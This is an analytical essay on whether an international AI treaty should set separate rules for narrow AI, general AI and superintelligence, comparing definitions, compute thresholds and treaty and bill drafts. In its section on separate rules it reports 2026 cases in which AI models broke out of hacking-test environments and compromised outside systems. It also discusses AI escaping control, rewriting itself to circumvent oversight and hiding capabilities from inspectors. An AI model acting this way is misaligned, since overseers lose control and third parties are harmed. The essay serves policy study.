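# Should an international treaty set different rules for narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence?

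## The three tiers and the treaty terms needed to discuss them

Writers on artificial intelligence often sort it into three classes. Narrow AI (artificial narrow intelligence, or ANI) does one task or a limited set of tasks, such as reading medical scans. General AI (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) matches or exceeds people across a broad range of intellectual work. Superintelligence (artificial superintelligence, or ASI) far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Some proposals for an international AI treaty attach different duties to each class, which makes the classes legal tiers. Drafters of such a treaty need to know what the three terms mean, how clear the boundaries between them are, and which clauses would depend on them.

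### Two accounts of the tiers

Jerome Glenn heads The Millennium Project, a think tank that studies the future, and chaired a panel on AGI for the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly. In *Why AGI Should be the World's Top Priority*, he counts as narrow AI both tools with a limited purpose, such as a program that diagnoses cancer or drives a car, and generative AI that writes code, makes pictures and summarises reports. General AI, which in his view did not exist when he wrote in 2025, could learn, reason abstractly, edit its own code to become more intelligent, and act on its own to solve many new problems about as well as people or better. Given a goal, it might query databases, phone people for information and write itself any new abilities it needed. Superintelligence would probably exceed all of humanity combined, set its own goals and act outside human control. Glenn compares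 the three tiers to children of different ages. Parents control their young children, have some control over their teenagers and have none over their adult children.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) gives scholarly definitions of the three tiers. Narrow AI performs a single function at human level or better but cannot adapt to new goals and contexts. General AI can learn and perform almost any intellectual task that a human can. Superintelligence surpasses people in virtually all domains and can "potentially" set its own goals, which is a weaker condition than Glenn's.

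Their examples of narrow AI are Siri, Alexa and ChatGPT, and they add that most experts still put today's AI in this class, though some disagree. ChatGPT fits the definition badly, because translating, writing code and explaining tax forms are not a single function in any ordinary sense. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026 AI had written hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch and moved a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. In both accounts, "narrow" has partly come to mean whatever AI we have now. That is harmless in an essay, but in a treaty it would create a class whose contents change every year under the same name.

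The two accounts also differ on general AI. If a system could do every desk job but could not alter its own code, O'Neill and colleagues would have to call it AGI. Glenn's description includes self-rewriting, so a lawyer could argue that the system does not qualify.

Glenn leaves a grey area between narrow and general AI, where he puts AI agents (systems that carry out a task in several steps, with some freedom to choose them) and general-purpose AI (systems usable for many tasks, whether or not they reach human level). *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, an earlier paper he wrote soon after ChatGPT appeared, illustrates the grey area with Gato, a DeepMind system that could perform 604 different tasks, from captioning images to stacking blocks with a robot arm. It discusses ChatGPT under the same heading, but his later essay counts generative AI as narrow. So one of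 the scheme's main advocates classified much the same kind of product differently within a few years, even though no regulator or defendant was pushing him to.

### Where the terms came from

None of the three terms began as a legal category. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a conference paper on how self-replicating machines might set off an arms race. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain and could replace a person in almost any industrial or military job, from running a mine to planning a battle. Gubrud discussed arms control at length, but the treaty he wanted soonest concerned weapons in space. He treated AGI as a source of instability and proposed no rules for it.

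The term was later coined a second time. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Ben Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book and thought their working title, "Real AI", too controversial. Shane Legg, who had once worked for Goertzel, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, dates this to 2001. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only years later. He also explains that "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil used as the opposite of "narrow AI", was unsuitable because philosophers already knew it as John Searle's name for a claim about whether machines have minds.

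Superintelligence has the longest history. The timeline in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) has a 1958 entry on John von Neumann, who saw technical progress speeding up towards some "singularity" in human affairs. Later entries cover I. J. Good's "ultraintelligent machine", which would repeatedly improve itself, and a 1993 talk to NASA by Vernor Vinge, who built on both men's ideas. Most later definitions resemble the one that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which aimed to forecast when superintelligence would arrive. He defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, social skills and wisdom. He expressly excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects, even though they can do things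 that no individual can.

Urban (2015), in *The artificial intelligence revolution*, an essay for general readers on the blog Wait But Why, described narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence as three "calibers" of AI. By 2024, treaty advocates had taken up the scheme. The Millennium Project's briefing note *AGI Background* called for a UN convention with one section on narrow AI and one on general AI.

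### Breadth and performance are different scales

The three classes differ in two ways: general AI does more kinds of task than narrow AI, while superintelligence mostly does the same kinds of task as general AI, but much better. A system can therefore be both narrow and superhuman. Glenn's earlier paper lists many such systems, including the chess computer Deep Blue, a lip-reading program and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Bostrom also allowed for this. *AI as IA* (2025) recounts his idea of "domain-specific" superintelligences, which are far better than people in one field and useless outside it.

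In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind, led by Meredith Ringel Morris, published a grid that rates AI performance and breadth separately. It has six levels of performance, from no AI to better than every human, and two columns for breadth.

| Performance compared with people | Narrow: a clearly scoped task or set of tasks | General: a wide range of non-physical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Better than everyone | AlphaFold; the chess engine Stockfish | Superintelligence |
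| 99th percentile of skilled adults | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | "Virtuoso" AGI |
| 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | "Competent" AGI |

On the grid, "narrow AI" is a whole column, "general AI" is most of another, and superintelligence is a single cell. A drafter who wants a duty to cover only superintelligence therefore has to specify both superhuman performance and broad abilities. A duty based on performance alone would also cover Stockfish, a chess program that people run on their phones, and one based on breadth alone would cover a mediocre office assistant.

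Even two columns may be too few. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use five levels of generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that they objected to the DeepMind grid because it made generality a matter of yes or no, and that they based their own levels on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied these are. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a column for "broad" systems between narrow and general. The other scale has a gap too. Genewein and colleagues take AGI to mean roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and concede that a system at expert level on all tasks, but no higher, would fall somewhere between AGI and superintelligence. They need no sharp line because they treat intelligence as a continuum, but a court would need one.

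Definitions of superintelligence also differ in whom the machine must outperform. O'Neill and colleagues compare it with human beings. Glenn expects it to exceed humanity combined. Genewein and colleagues require it to reliably outdo tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. A machine slightly better than the best human in every field would satisfy Bostrom's "practically every field" but perhaps not his "much smarter", and it would fall far short of the standard set by Genewein and colleagues.

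Glenn's definitions also use a third scale, autonomy. In his earlier paper, people set the goals of general AI, and superintelligence is general AI so advanced that it sets its own. Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence has no such condition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that performance-based definitions of AGI generally do not address autonomy either. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, does include it, and reserves "full" AGI for systems that autonomously do roughly all human intellectual work at expert level or beyond. If a treaty bans AI that sets its own goals, the builder of an immensely capable but obedient system can say that the ban does not cover that system.

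### Training compute

Training compute is attractive as a basis for thresholds because a developer can estimate it before training a model, whereas nobody can measure the model's breadth or performance until it exists.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. A language model starts as a large set of random numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer feeds it text piece by piece, compares its prediction of the next piece with the actual text, and adjusts the parameters to make later predictions slightly better. Engineers estimate that this takes about six operations per parameter for each piece of text. GPT-3, an ancestor of the first ChatGPT model, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion pieces of text,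 so its training took around 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or a 3 followed by 23 zeros.

The largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, according to Genewein and colleagues. O'Neill and colleagues give a similar rate, with a doubling time of five to six months for 2010 to 2024. Meanwhile, the compute needed for a given result has been shrinking because researchers keep finding more efficient methods. Genewein and colleagues put the fall at about threefold a year and cite a newer estimate of sixfold.

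Suppose a treaty applies to models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, because no model trained with less has a certain dangerous ability. If the training compute needed for that ability falls threefold each year, a developer can reach it with about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP after two years and less than 4 × 10²³ after three. If the threshold stayed fixed, the treaty would not cover those models.

Training compute is also only a rough proxy for a model's tier, because it measures what goes into the model. The same number of operations could produce a broad chatbot or a model specialized in protein shapes, so the figure does not show which column of the grid a model belongs in. It leaves out the computing that a finished model uses while it works on a problem, and developers now get part of their gains from that computing.

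### What a treaty has to contain

A treaty is an agreement between states, and it binds only the states that consent to it. Companies develop most leading AI models but are not parties to treaties, and this affects much of the drafting. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is a convenient example of the parts of a treaty, since it deals with a technology that has both peaceful and deadly uses.

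The scope clause of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which defines what the treaty covers, includes toxic chemicals and their precursors unless they are intended for permitted purposes. The treaty also places particular chemicals on three lists, each with its own rules on production and inspection, so there is precedent for tiers in treaty law. However, a chemist can identify the listed substances in a laboratory, and no comparable test exists for general intelligence. An AI treaty's scope clause would also have to specify which activities it covers (training a model, selling it, running it) and whether it includes military systems.

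The next term is duties on states, which are the things each government must do or refrain from doing. The chemical convention forbids its parties to develop, produce or stockpile chemical weapons. It also requires them to pass criminal laws against the same conduct by people and firms on their territory, which is how a treaty reaches companies. Glenn calls for a similar two-step arrangement for AGI, with national licensing coordinated by the United Nations.

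Verification is how parties to a treaty check on one another, usually through declarations and inspections. Gubrud thought this more feasible than sceptics do, since states can let their treaty partners keep monitoring equipment on their soil, and a large build-up of arms is hard to hide. Software is harder to verify. Glenn points out that an AI able to rewrite its own code would need a continuous audit, because it would change between yearly audits like those of a company's accounts.

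A treaty needs consequences for any breach that a check finds. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention can suspend a state's rights under it and take grave cases to the UN Security Council. Glenn describes a future in which a treaty authorises Interpol to immediately freeze any AGI that is unlicensed or fails its audit. Interpol currently passes information between national police forces and has no power to do this, so the treaty would have to create that power as well as the rule it enforces.

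How an AI treaty can be amended may determine whether it works. By default, a change to a treaty binds only the states that accept it, and collecting acceptances takes years. Drafters get around this by putting technical details in annexes that can be amended more quickly. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention used this procedure in 2019 to add the Novichok nerve agents. A compute threshold that loses its meaning in two or three years should go in such an annex, if the treaty includes one at all. Glenn's earlier paper allows ten, twenty or more years to create and ratify a treaty on AGI, so the treaty's definitions could be outdated before it enters into force.

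Finally, a treaty needs terms for how a state may leave. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a departing state to give 90 days' notice and to state that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Gubrud warned that in a serious crisis, the threat of violence alone would probably drive states out of a weak control regime. Whether 90 days is a safe notice period for AI depends on what systems a departing state could train in that time.

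Which parts of a treaty, if any, need to differ for narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence? A ban on building superintelligence and a testing rule for software that reads scans would impose very different duties, but they could share an amendment procedure and an exit clause.

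## Deciding whether the tiers need separate rules

The main argument for separate rules is that each tier would do harm in a different way. Jerome Glenn has made it in several essays. Laid out step by step, it has four premises:

1. Narrow AI does harm mainly when people misuse it.
2. People can misuse general AI too, but general AI may also do harm by acting on its own.
3. Once superintelligence exists, people may be unable to correct it or switch it off.
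4. A rule has to address whatever causes the harm, and has to apply while people can still prevent or repair it.

If all four are true, the tiers need different kinds of rules. Narrow AI needs rules about what people do with it. General AI also needs rules about how developers build and control it. Rules on superintelligence are useful only if they apply before anyone has built it.

Glenn's earlier paper describes a misuse of narrow AI. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals built a program called MegaSyn to design new medicines. When its users set it to search for poisons instead, it listed 40,000 toxic molecules, some of them new, in under six hours. The danger came from the people who gave the instructions, so a law against seeking or making poisons applies to the right people. With general AI, there may be no such person. If a system of the kind Glenn describes did damage while pursuing its goal,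 nobody would have intended the damage, so a rule against misuse would not apply to anyone.

Glenn also argues that some of the harm would be permanent. Once self-improving systems are part of power grids, banks and hospitals, it may be impossible to restore reliable human oversight. He makes this claim about general AI, so in his account people could lose the ability to correct these systems before superintelligence arrives.

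The premises are about misuse, independent action and the chance of correction, but the tiers mostly measure how many things a system can do, and how well. The argument therefore supports separate rules for the tiers only if systems begin to act independently and escape control at the same point as they gain breadth and skill. Events in 2026 suggest that they don't. In July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a closed environment in which it was testing their hacking skills, and had compromised the working systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had got into the systems of three organisations. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) attributes the Anthropic cases to a misunderstanding with an outside evaluator that left the test environment connected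 to the internet. Glenn's scheme puts models like these in the narrow tier or in the grey area above it. Nobody had wanted them to attack those targets, so independent action has already begun below the border where his argument places it.

Carelessness is also missing from the argument. ITWeb's opinion article *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* argues that an unreliable AI system with access, authority and too little oversight can do major harm without any ambitions of its own. The Anthropic cases fit that description better than they fit misuse or rebellion. A drafter who accepts Glenn's reasoning should probably apply the duties of control to any system that can take a series of steps without a person's approval, whatever its tier.

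### The proposal for a two-section convention

On 9 September 2024, The Millennium Project and two partner organisations took Glenn's argument to the United Nations in an open letter to Philémon Yang, the incoming president of the General Assembly. The 230 signatories, from politics, business and universities, asked for a special session on AGI, at which the Assembly would create a "committee of the willing" to draft a UN Convention on AI. According to The Millennium Project's *Open letter to the President of UNGA* (2024), the convention would have one section on narrow AI and one on general AI, and it might lead to a UN agency for all AI. The signatories left the contents of both sections to the committee.

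Supporters wanted a section on general AI because they thought no government had begun to regulate it. The Millennium Project had argued in its June briefing that the EU's AI Act, the Bletchley Declaration of 28 governments and a US-led General Assembly resolution all dealt with narrow AI. That is hard to accept for the first two. The AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose models, and the governments at Bletchley were worried mainly about highly capable general-purpose models, including the chance of losing control of them. Under Glenn's definitions, these models fall between narrow and general AI. The committee would have had to assign them to one section or the other, and that choice would have decided what most of the leading AI companies had to do.

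The convention would have had no section on superintelligence, although Glenn fears that tier most. He thinks no rule could control a superintelligence once it existed, and general AI might turn into one without anybody noticing. To him, the only way to influence the outcome therefore seems to be governing the "initial conditions" of general AI, such as the values developers build in, an off-switch the system cannot disable and continuous auditing. He makes the same argument by comparison with parents, who have to concentrate on the passage from childhood to adolescence if they want their children to become good adults.

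This explains why a treaty cannot give orders to a superintelligence, but not why it should give none to the people who might build one. A clause forbidding states to build superintelligence, or to let companies build it, would bind people while they were still in charge. Glenn's omission also depends on the assumption, which he admits in a note, that superintelligence will grow out of general AI. He accepts that it could develop in parallel or independently, in which case its developer might never need the AGI licence on which his scheme relies. He also doesn't claim to know whether the step from general AI to superintelligence would be almost immediate, take years or never happen. If it were almost immediate, regulators would get no second chance after licensing the general system.

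The request has since narrowed. By November 2025, in the Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Glenn was asking for a framework convention on AGI alone. He also signed the Club of Rome's *Open letter to the President of the UN General Assembly*, whose signatories wanted a special session on AGI and did not mention a treaty section on narrow AI. One reason to keep the subjects apart is political. In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), a set of slides for former presidents of the General Assembly, Glenn reports a complaint from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, that the panel has no working group on AGI and that most of its members worry more about present harms, inequality and concentrated power. Negotiators of a joint treaty might well focus on those concerns too, rather than on AGI.

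Glenn now divides general AI into three stages. The slides describe "early" AGI as a system that equals or surpasses people in diverse intellectual tasks, which some people think has arrived. "Mid" AGI can rewrite its own code, and "later" AGI is on its way to becoming superintelligence. In *Work must begin today on forging international agreements on global governance* (2026), Glenn asks for red lines and for risk tiers inside the AGI convention, ranging from standards and licences to joint research facilities for riskier systems. The threshold that matters most to his argument, when a system starts rewriting itself, now falls within the general tier.

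### An early legal treatment

About eight years before the open letter, two Canadian lawyers, Castel and Castel, treated superintelligence as a problem for international law in *The Road to Artificial Super-Intelligence*. They thought that machines programmed for particular tasks posed no existential threat. They put the autonomous weapons of the time in this group, but thought states should either ban them or keep them under human control. In their view, the existential danger would begin with machines of general human intelligence that repeatedly rewrote their own software until they surpassed us.

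They considered a ban on creating such machines and rejected it. They argued that states had never managed to stop a technology by blocking research, that powerful states would want the economic advantage, and that a ban would be hard to monitor. They also doubted that a ban on autonomous weapons could be monitored, because an engineer with a personal computer could work for a government in secret. Even nuclear-style inspections, they argued, would probably not stop a cheater from getting ahead.

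They wanted all members of the UN to develop superintelligence together, as groups of states had done with the International Space Station and the Large Hadron Collider. In law it would be the "common heritage of mankind", the status that the law of the sea gives to the deep seabed, so no state or company could own it. Licensed organisations could use it for peaceful purposes under an international authority. Programmers would build in the values that states have accepted in human rights treaties and the first two of the novelist Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people and require it to obey them.

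Parts of this plan conflict with the danger that Castel and Castel describe. They expect a superintelligent machine to free itself from its original instructions, which would include Asimov's laws. A state that would cheat on a ban could also cheat on a joint project by running a second one at home. Their pessimism about inspection is outdated, at least for the largest models. Llerena (2023), in *Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence*, explains that training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, which is much harder to hide than one engineer with a computer. But the compute needed for a given result keeps falling, so this advantage for inspectors may not last.

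### Rival designs

Llerena, a lawyer, proposed sorting AI by tiers of risk because he thought definitions of AI were a poor foundation for global rules, and partly so that the regime would leave minor applications alone. His proposal covers only AI that could threaten humanity's survival or its long-term future. In such a regime, a narrow program that designs pathogens could face the same duties as a general system with the same ability, which seems right, since the pathogens would be equally deadly. The weakness is that somebody has to assess the risk. That is manageable for a program that reads medical scans, but people use some models for thousands of purposes, many of which the developer never thought of, so there is no clear point at which the assessment is complete.

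A related idea is to ban AGI that is *misaligned*, meaning that it does not reliably act as people intend. The legal scholar José Villalobos Ruiz is working on such a treaty, which would leave well-aligned AGI legal. His project, described in Future of Life Institute's *International Treaty on the Prohibition of Misaligned Artificial General Intelligence*, starts by comparing existing laws prohibiting technologies that could threaten human existence. The treaty would directly address what people fear, but regulators would have to establish whether a system was aligned, and O'Neill and colleagues note that alignment is currently an unsolved problem.

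Other designers have wanted one prohibition for human-level AI and everything above it. Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafted a ban on developing any model above an agreed amount of training compute. *Taking control* (2023) set out a timetable in which the United States and the United Kingdom would cap compute at home, and the first to do so would draft the treaty. Most of the main AI powers would sign within a year of Britain's AI Safety Summit, and an international AGI consortium would enforce the cap. That deadline passed in November 2024 without a treaty. The great advantage of a compute cap is that nobody needs to decide which tier a model belongs to, but it can also stop a very large narrow model and miss a small, efficient general one.

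By September 2026, Andrea Miotti had changed his position. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he asked governments to ban only superintelligence. He called other AI vital for defence, science and the economy, and wanted its development to continue. He had also given up on the strong international body and instead proposed a coalition of states that would ban superintelligence at home, make bilateral agreements with others, and use the West's control of advanced chips to verify compliance and deter violations. He thought that slowing development, as the heads of several AI companies had suggested, would do nothing about the risk of extinction.

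Miotti's article does not explain the change, but the political attraction is plain. Governments that want AI for their armies and economies can support a ban on something they don't yet have. But such a ban is harder to check than a compute limit. An inspector can estimate how much compute a training run has used, but nobody can safely observe what Miotti now wants to forbid, which he describes as swarms of autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human can control. The British bill he supports would therefore also restrict "precursors", the inputs that could help someone build superintelligence, and some of those are bound to be inputs to ordinary AI as well. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) combines the designs more openly. The draft agreement bans superintelligence in its first article and sets compute thresholds in its second.

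A ban can cover more than its name suggests. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on "artificial superintelligence". The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes a ban on systems that exceed human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. But the summary of the bill in MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which is the usual definition of general AI. If that wording becomes law, the ban will apply to human-level systems as well as the superintelligence its sponsors say it targets.

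### Objections to separation

Capability grows by degrees, so any border between tiers can look arbitrary. O'Neill and colleagues cite a framework that scores AI on ten kinds of mental ability, where 100% means general AI. GPT-4 scored 27% in 2023 and GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025, and nothing suggests that a model changes in kind over the last few points. Others say there is a jump, including Fucsko (2026), who calls AGI a "categorical, not incremental" transformation in *A Necessary Precaution*. Yet the signatories of the Club of Rome letter that she defends believe that early forms of AGI have already appeared. If they are right, the world has reached AGI without that transformation, which would presumably come with more advanced forms that can rewrite themselves.

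Advocates of tiers can answer that lawmakers often set limits on continuous quantities, such as blood alcohol, even though no exact level makes a driver dangerous. Those limits work because police can measure the alcohol, and the three tiers are not yet tied to anything measurable. Donovan (2025), in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, objects that it is unclear how anyone would measure superintelligence at all. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, argues that the word "intelligence" is itself a problem because it covers reasoning, perception, planning and other unrelated processes. He also reports that Donald Trump proposed to the General Assembly in September 2026 that frontier AI, the most advanced kind now available, be called "super intelligence". A treaty's own definition would prevail over that usage, so the naming is a less serious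 problem than measurement.

One model can also belong to several tiers. Suppose a hospital uses a general-purpose model only to read scans. In that use, the model is narrow AI, but the developer sells the same model to firms that let it write software and run their accounts. The model may also be superhuman at mathematics and poor at remembering last week's conversation, since current models have a profile that O'Neill and colleagues call "jagged". If the treaty assigns each system to a single tier, the hospital and the developer will each argue for the tier that suits them.

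Attaching duties to people and activities solves this problem. Glenn himself suggested different rules for developers, sellers, buyers and users of AGI. The developer would meet the duties for everything the model can do, and the hospital would meet those for medical software. If the hospital later let the model order drugs by itself, the hospital's duties would grow, even though the model had not changed. I think most critics of tiers could accept this.

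 Half of it is their own design, since the hospital's duties depend on use and risk.

Developers may also stop just short of a boundary. If a treaty bans superintelligence but licenses general AI, a company can build the most capable system that still counts as general and hold back the last improvement. If the boundary is a compute limit, and the compute needed for a given result falls threefold a year, a company that stays at 90% of the limit can make up the missing tenth through better methods in about five weeks.

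Drafters have responded in two ways. The Sanders and Casar bill, in MeriTalk's summary, also covers a system that "can easily be modified" to reach the forbidden level. This would cover a company that has an improvement ready but hasn't applied it, though a court would have to decide what "easily" means. The draft treaty on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a 2025 book about superintelligence, creates a buffer zone. Under its *Article I*, states may permit some AI that stays far from superintelligence, but only under international supervision, and states outside the treaty may not have it at all. The buffer is the more robust approach, but it weakens the promise that a ban on superintelligence leaves other AI unrestricted, because the most capable general systems would be inside the buffer.

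The last objection is that tiers direct attention to the wrong thing. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that people and organisations will set the pace of change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand attacks and failures, to become central to managing the risks. An earlier paper by Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology*, calls the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent and warns that drastic measures against it would make things much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology.

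Supporters of separate rules can reply that institutions need time to adapt, and that they might not have any if a system can improve itself. Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously. They plan regular tests of whether AI can do open-ended AI research, and in the first ones expert reviewers rejected the papers that the AI agents had written. The two sides disagree mainly about how likely runaway improvement is and how much warning there would be. They also weigh the possible mistakes differently. Building an uncontrollable machine would be irreversible, unlike an unnecessary ban, which states can repeal. But a licensing system that left a few companies in charge of the technology might also be hard to undo. Some duties make sense on either view and need no tiers. For example, a hospital or a power company should secure its systems against attack whether the attacker uses narrow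 or general AI.

### A four-part test

A drafter can examine each proposed boundary between tiers by comparing the systems on either side. The answers about harm, repair and responsibility show whether separate rules would be useful, and the answer about inspection shows whether they would work.

| Question | What a difference would justify |
|---|---|
| Does the harm come from a different source? | Duties on users against misuse; duties on developers to control systems that act on their own |
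| Can people still undo the harm? | Recalls and compensation if they can; licences or bans in advance if they cannot |
| Whom can the law hold to a duty? | Liability for the user where a user is in control; earlier duties on developers and states where no one is |
| What can inspectors observe? | Product tests where a test settles the matter; checks on chips, data centres and research where it does not |

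The source of harm differs between systems that wait for instructions, such as MegaSyn, and systems that act for long periods without them, such as the models that broke into Hugging Face. A border between narrow and general AI matches this difference only if the treaty's definition of general AI includes autonomy. The source of harm is much the same for general AI and superintelligence, since either could act on its own, but superintelligence could do damage on a larger scale.

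The best reason for treating superintelligence separately is that the harm it does may be impossible to reverse. A manufacturer can withdraw a faulty scan reader, even if some patients have already suffered. A developer can switch off a general system unless someone has stolen or published the model. If Glenn and Miotti are right about superintelligence, no remedy would work after the first accident, so a duty that begins then would be worthless. Some narrow tools also need controls in advance, because nobody can recall a list of new poisons once it has spread.

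Castel and Castel are still the most useful source on responsibility. The International Criminal Court can try only natural persons, so it cannot try a machine. To convict a programmer, a commander or a political leader, prosecutors would have to prove that this person understood the consequences of using the machine. Victims seeking reparation from a state would have to show that the machine's act was attributable to it, which might be impossible once the machine was no longer under the state's control. Holding someone responsible therefore becomes harder as machines become more independent, and the remedy is to place the duty earlier, on the decision to build or release the system. *Treaty-Following AI* considers having AI agents follow the text of a treaty themselves, and it examines how far states would be responsible for them. That might work for agents whose obedience people can check,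 but it offers little protection against a superintelligence that can rewrite the part of itself that makes it obey.

Separate rules are hardest to apply to inspection. An inspector can test a narrow system that reads medical scans by giving it a thousand scans with known diagnoses and counting its mistakes. No such test covers everything a general system might do, and Glenn asks whether an AGI could be inspected at all if it did not want to be, and whether it could be kept from knowing how its examiners were judging it. The aim for superintelligence is that nobody ever builds it, so inspectors would have to look at chips, data centres and research, which companies also use to build general AI. An inspector who finds a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips learns that somebody could be training a very capable model, but not which tier the model will reach. A treaty can prohibit superintelligence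 separately, but to enforce that ban, inspectors will need access to the places where companies build general AI.

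## Writing definitions that sort real systems

An inspector with access to a data centre still has to decide what kind of AI the company is building, and the treaty's definitions determine what evidence the inspector needs. Drafters have tried three approaches. Capability-based definitions classify a system by how well it performs, usually compared with people. Effect-based definitions classify it by the harm it could cause, and input-based definitions by what went into it, usually training compute.

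An authority can estimate compute before training by multiplying the number of chips by their planned running time, but it can measure performance only once there is a model to test. Nobody can safely test whether a model could overthrow a government, so the authority has to either infer this from lesser skills, such as breaking into computers, or wait until the harm occurs.

| Type of definition | What an authority must prove | When it can prove it | How it fails |
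|---|---|---|---|
| Capability-based | The system reaches a set level on certain tasks, compared with certain people | After training, by testing | The answer changes with the tasks and people chosen, and a system may hide what it can do |
| Effect-based | The system could cause the harm | Indirectly after testing; conclusively only after the harm | A court rejects the forecast, or the proof comes too late |
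| Input-based | Training used more than a set amount of compute | Before training, by estimate; afterwards, from records | Small, efficient models escape it, and large harmless ones don't |

This timing is a problem for any ban on development, because a company breaks such a ban by working on a system that doesn't exist yet. If the definition depends on performance or harm, a prosecutor has to show what an unfinished model would have become.

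### Two versions of the American ban

The definition in the American ban changed within three weeks. On 3 September 2026, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set the threshold at "match or exceed" across "a broad range" of tasks, wording that would have covered general AI. The bill itself was still "forthcoming" that day, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Sanders.

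The wording was different when the two lawmakers introduced the bill on 23 September. Their press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, describes AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the test in the bill text is whether a system beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The later wording stands, so a system that only equals people no longer counts as superintelligence. The bill was in committee when Tom's Guide described its progress in *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

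The change narrows the ban less than it seems to. The bill's test, as Stan and the press release describe it, lacks two usual conditions. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* includes both, requiring superiority to the *best* humans in *nearly all* cognitive domains. "Most" ordinarily means more than half, "exceeds" requires no particular margin, and "human" could mean a typical adult, a trained specialist or the best person alive. If a court chose the typical adult, a system slightly better than that adult in 51 fields out of 100 would count as superintelligence. On the DeepMind grid, the same system would rank around "Competent" AGI, three levels below superintelligence. The sponsors removed the word that plainly covered general AI, but the definition can still cover much of that tier.

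The bill's other test, the ability to destroy or disempower humanity, is based on effects, and a system needs to meet only one of the two tests. In the summary of 3 September, disempowerment included "overthrowing or undermining" the US government, but the press release of 23 September mentioned only overthrowing it. This was an improvement, because a program that spreads convincing rumours might undermine a government with no prospect of ruling anyone. But overthrowing the US government still counts as disempowering humanity, and other states would probably not accept that in a treaty unless it protected their governments too.

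Because either test is enough, a program that could design and release an extinction-level virus, and do nothing else, would count as superintelligent under the bill. That makes sense if the aim is to prevent catastrophe, but it puts a narrow system in the top tier. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that the American and British bills come amid growing fear that powerful systems will escape human control. But the performance test compares a system with humans and doesn't measure control, so an obedient system could meet it.

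The bill also names warning signs, which it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Examiners can look for each of these, which makes them more practical than a forecast about humanity's future. However, they vary greatly in seriousness, since any program that plays poker well can deceive humans.

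### Requiring several traits at once

Some of the September wording seems to come from an older bill. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a government programme to test advanced AI. Their definition, in the copy at AGORA, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), an archive of AI laws, also uses "match or exceed", and it too covers AI that "can easily be modified" to reach the specified level. But it requires three traits together. The AI must be able to:

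- work autonomously and effectively for long stretches in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives;
- match or exceed people across most domains or tasks;
- potentially modify or enhance its own functions in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control.

Requiring all three traits avoids some of the problems of a performance test. A chess engine falls outside the definition because it lacks breadth, and so does a brilliant system that only answers questions, because it doesn't pursue broad objectives. The word "match" also caused fewer problems in this bill, since a human-level system would still need the other two traits to qualify. Sanders and Casar used "match or exceed" in their summary but left out the conditions that had limited it.

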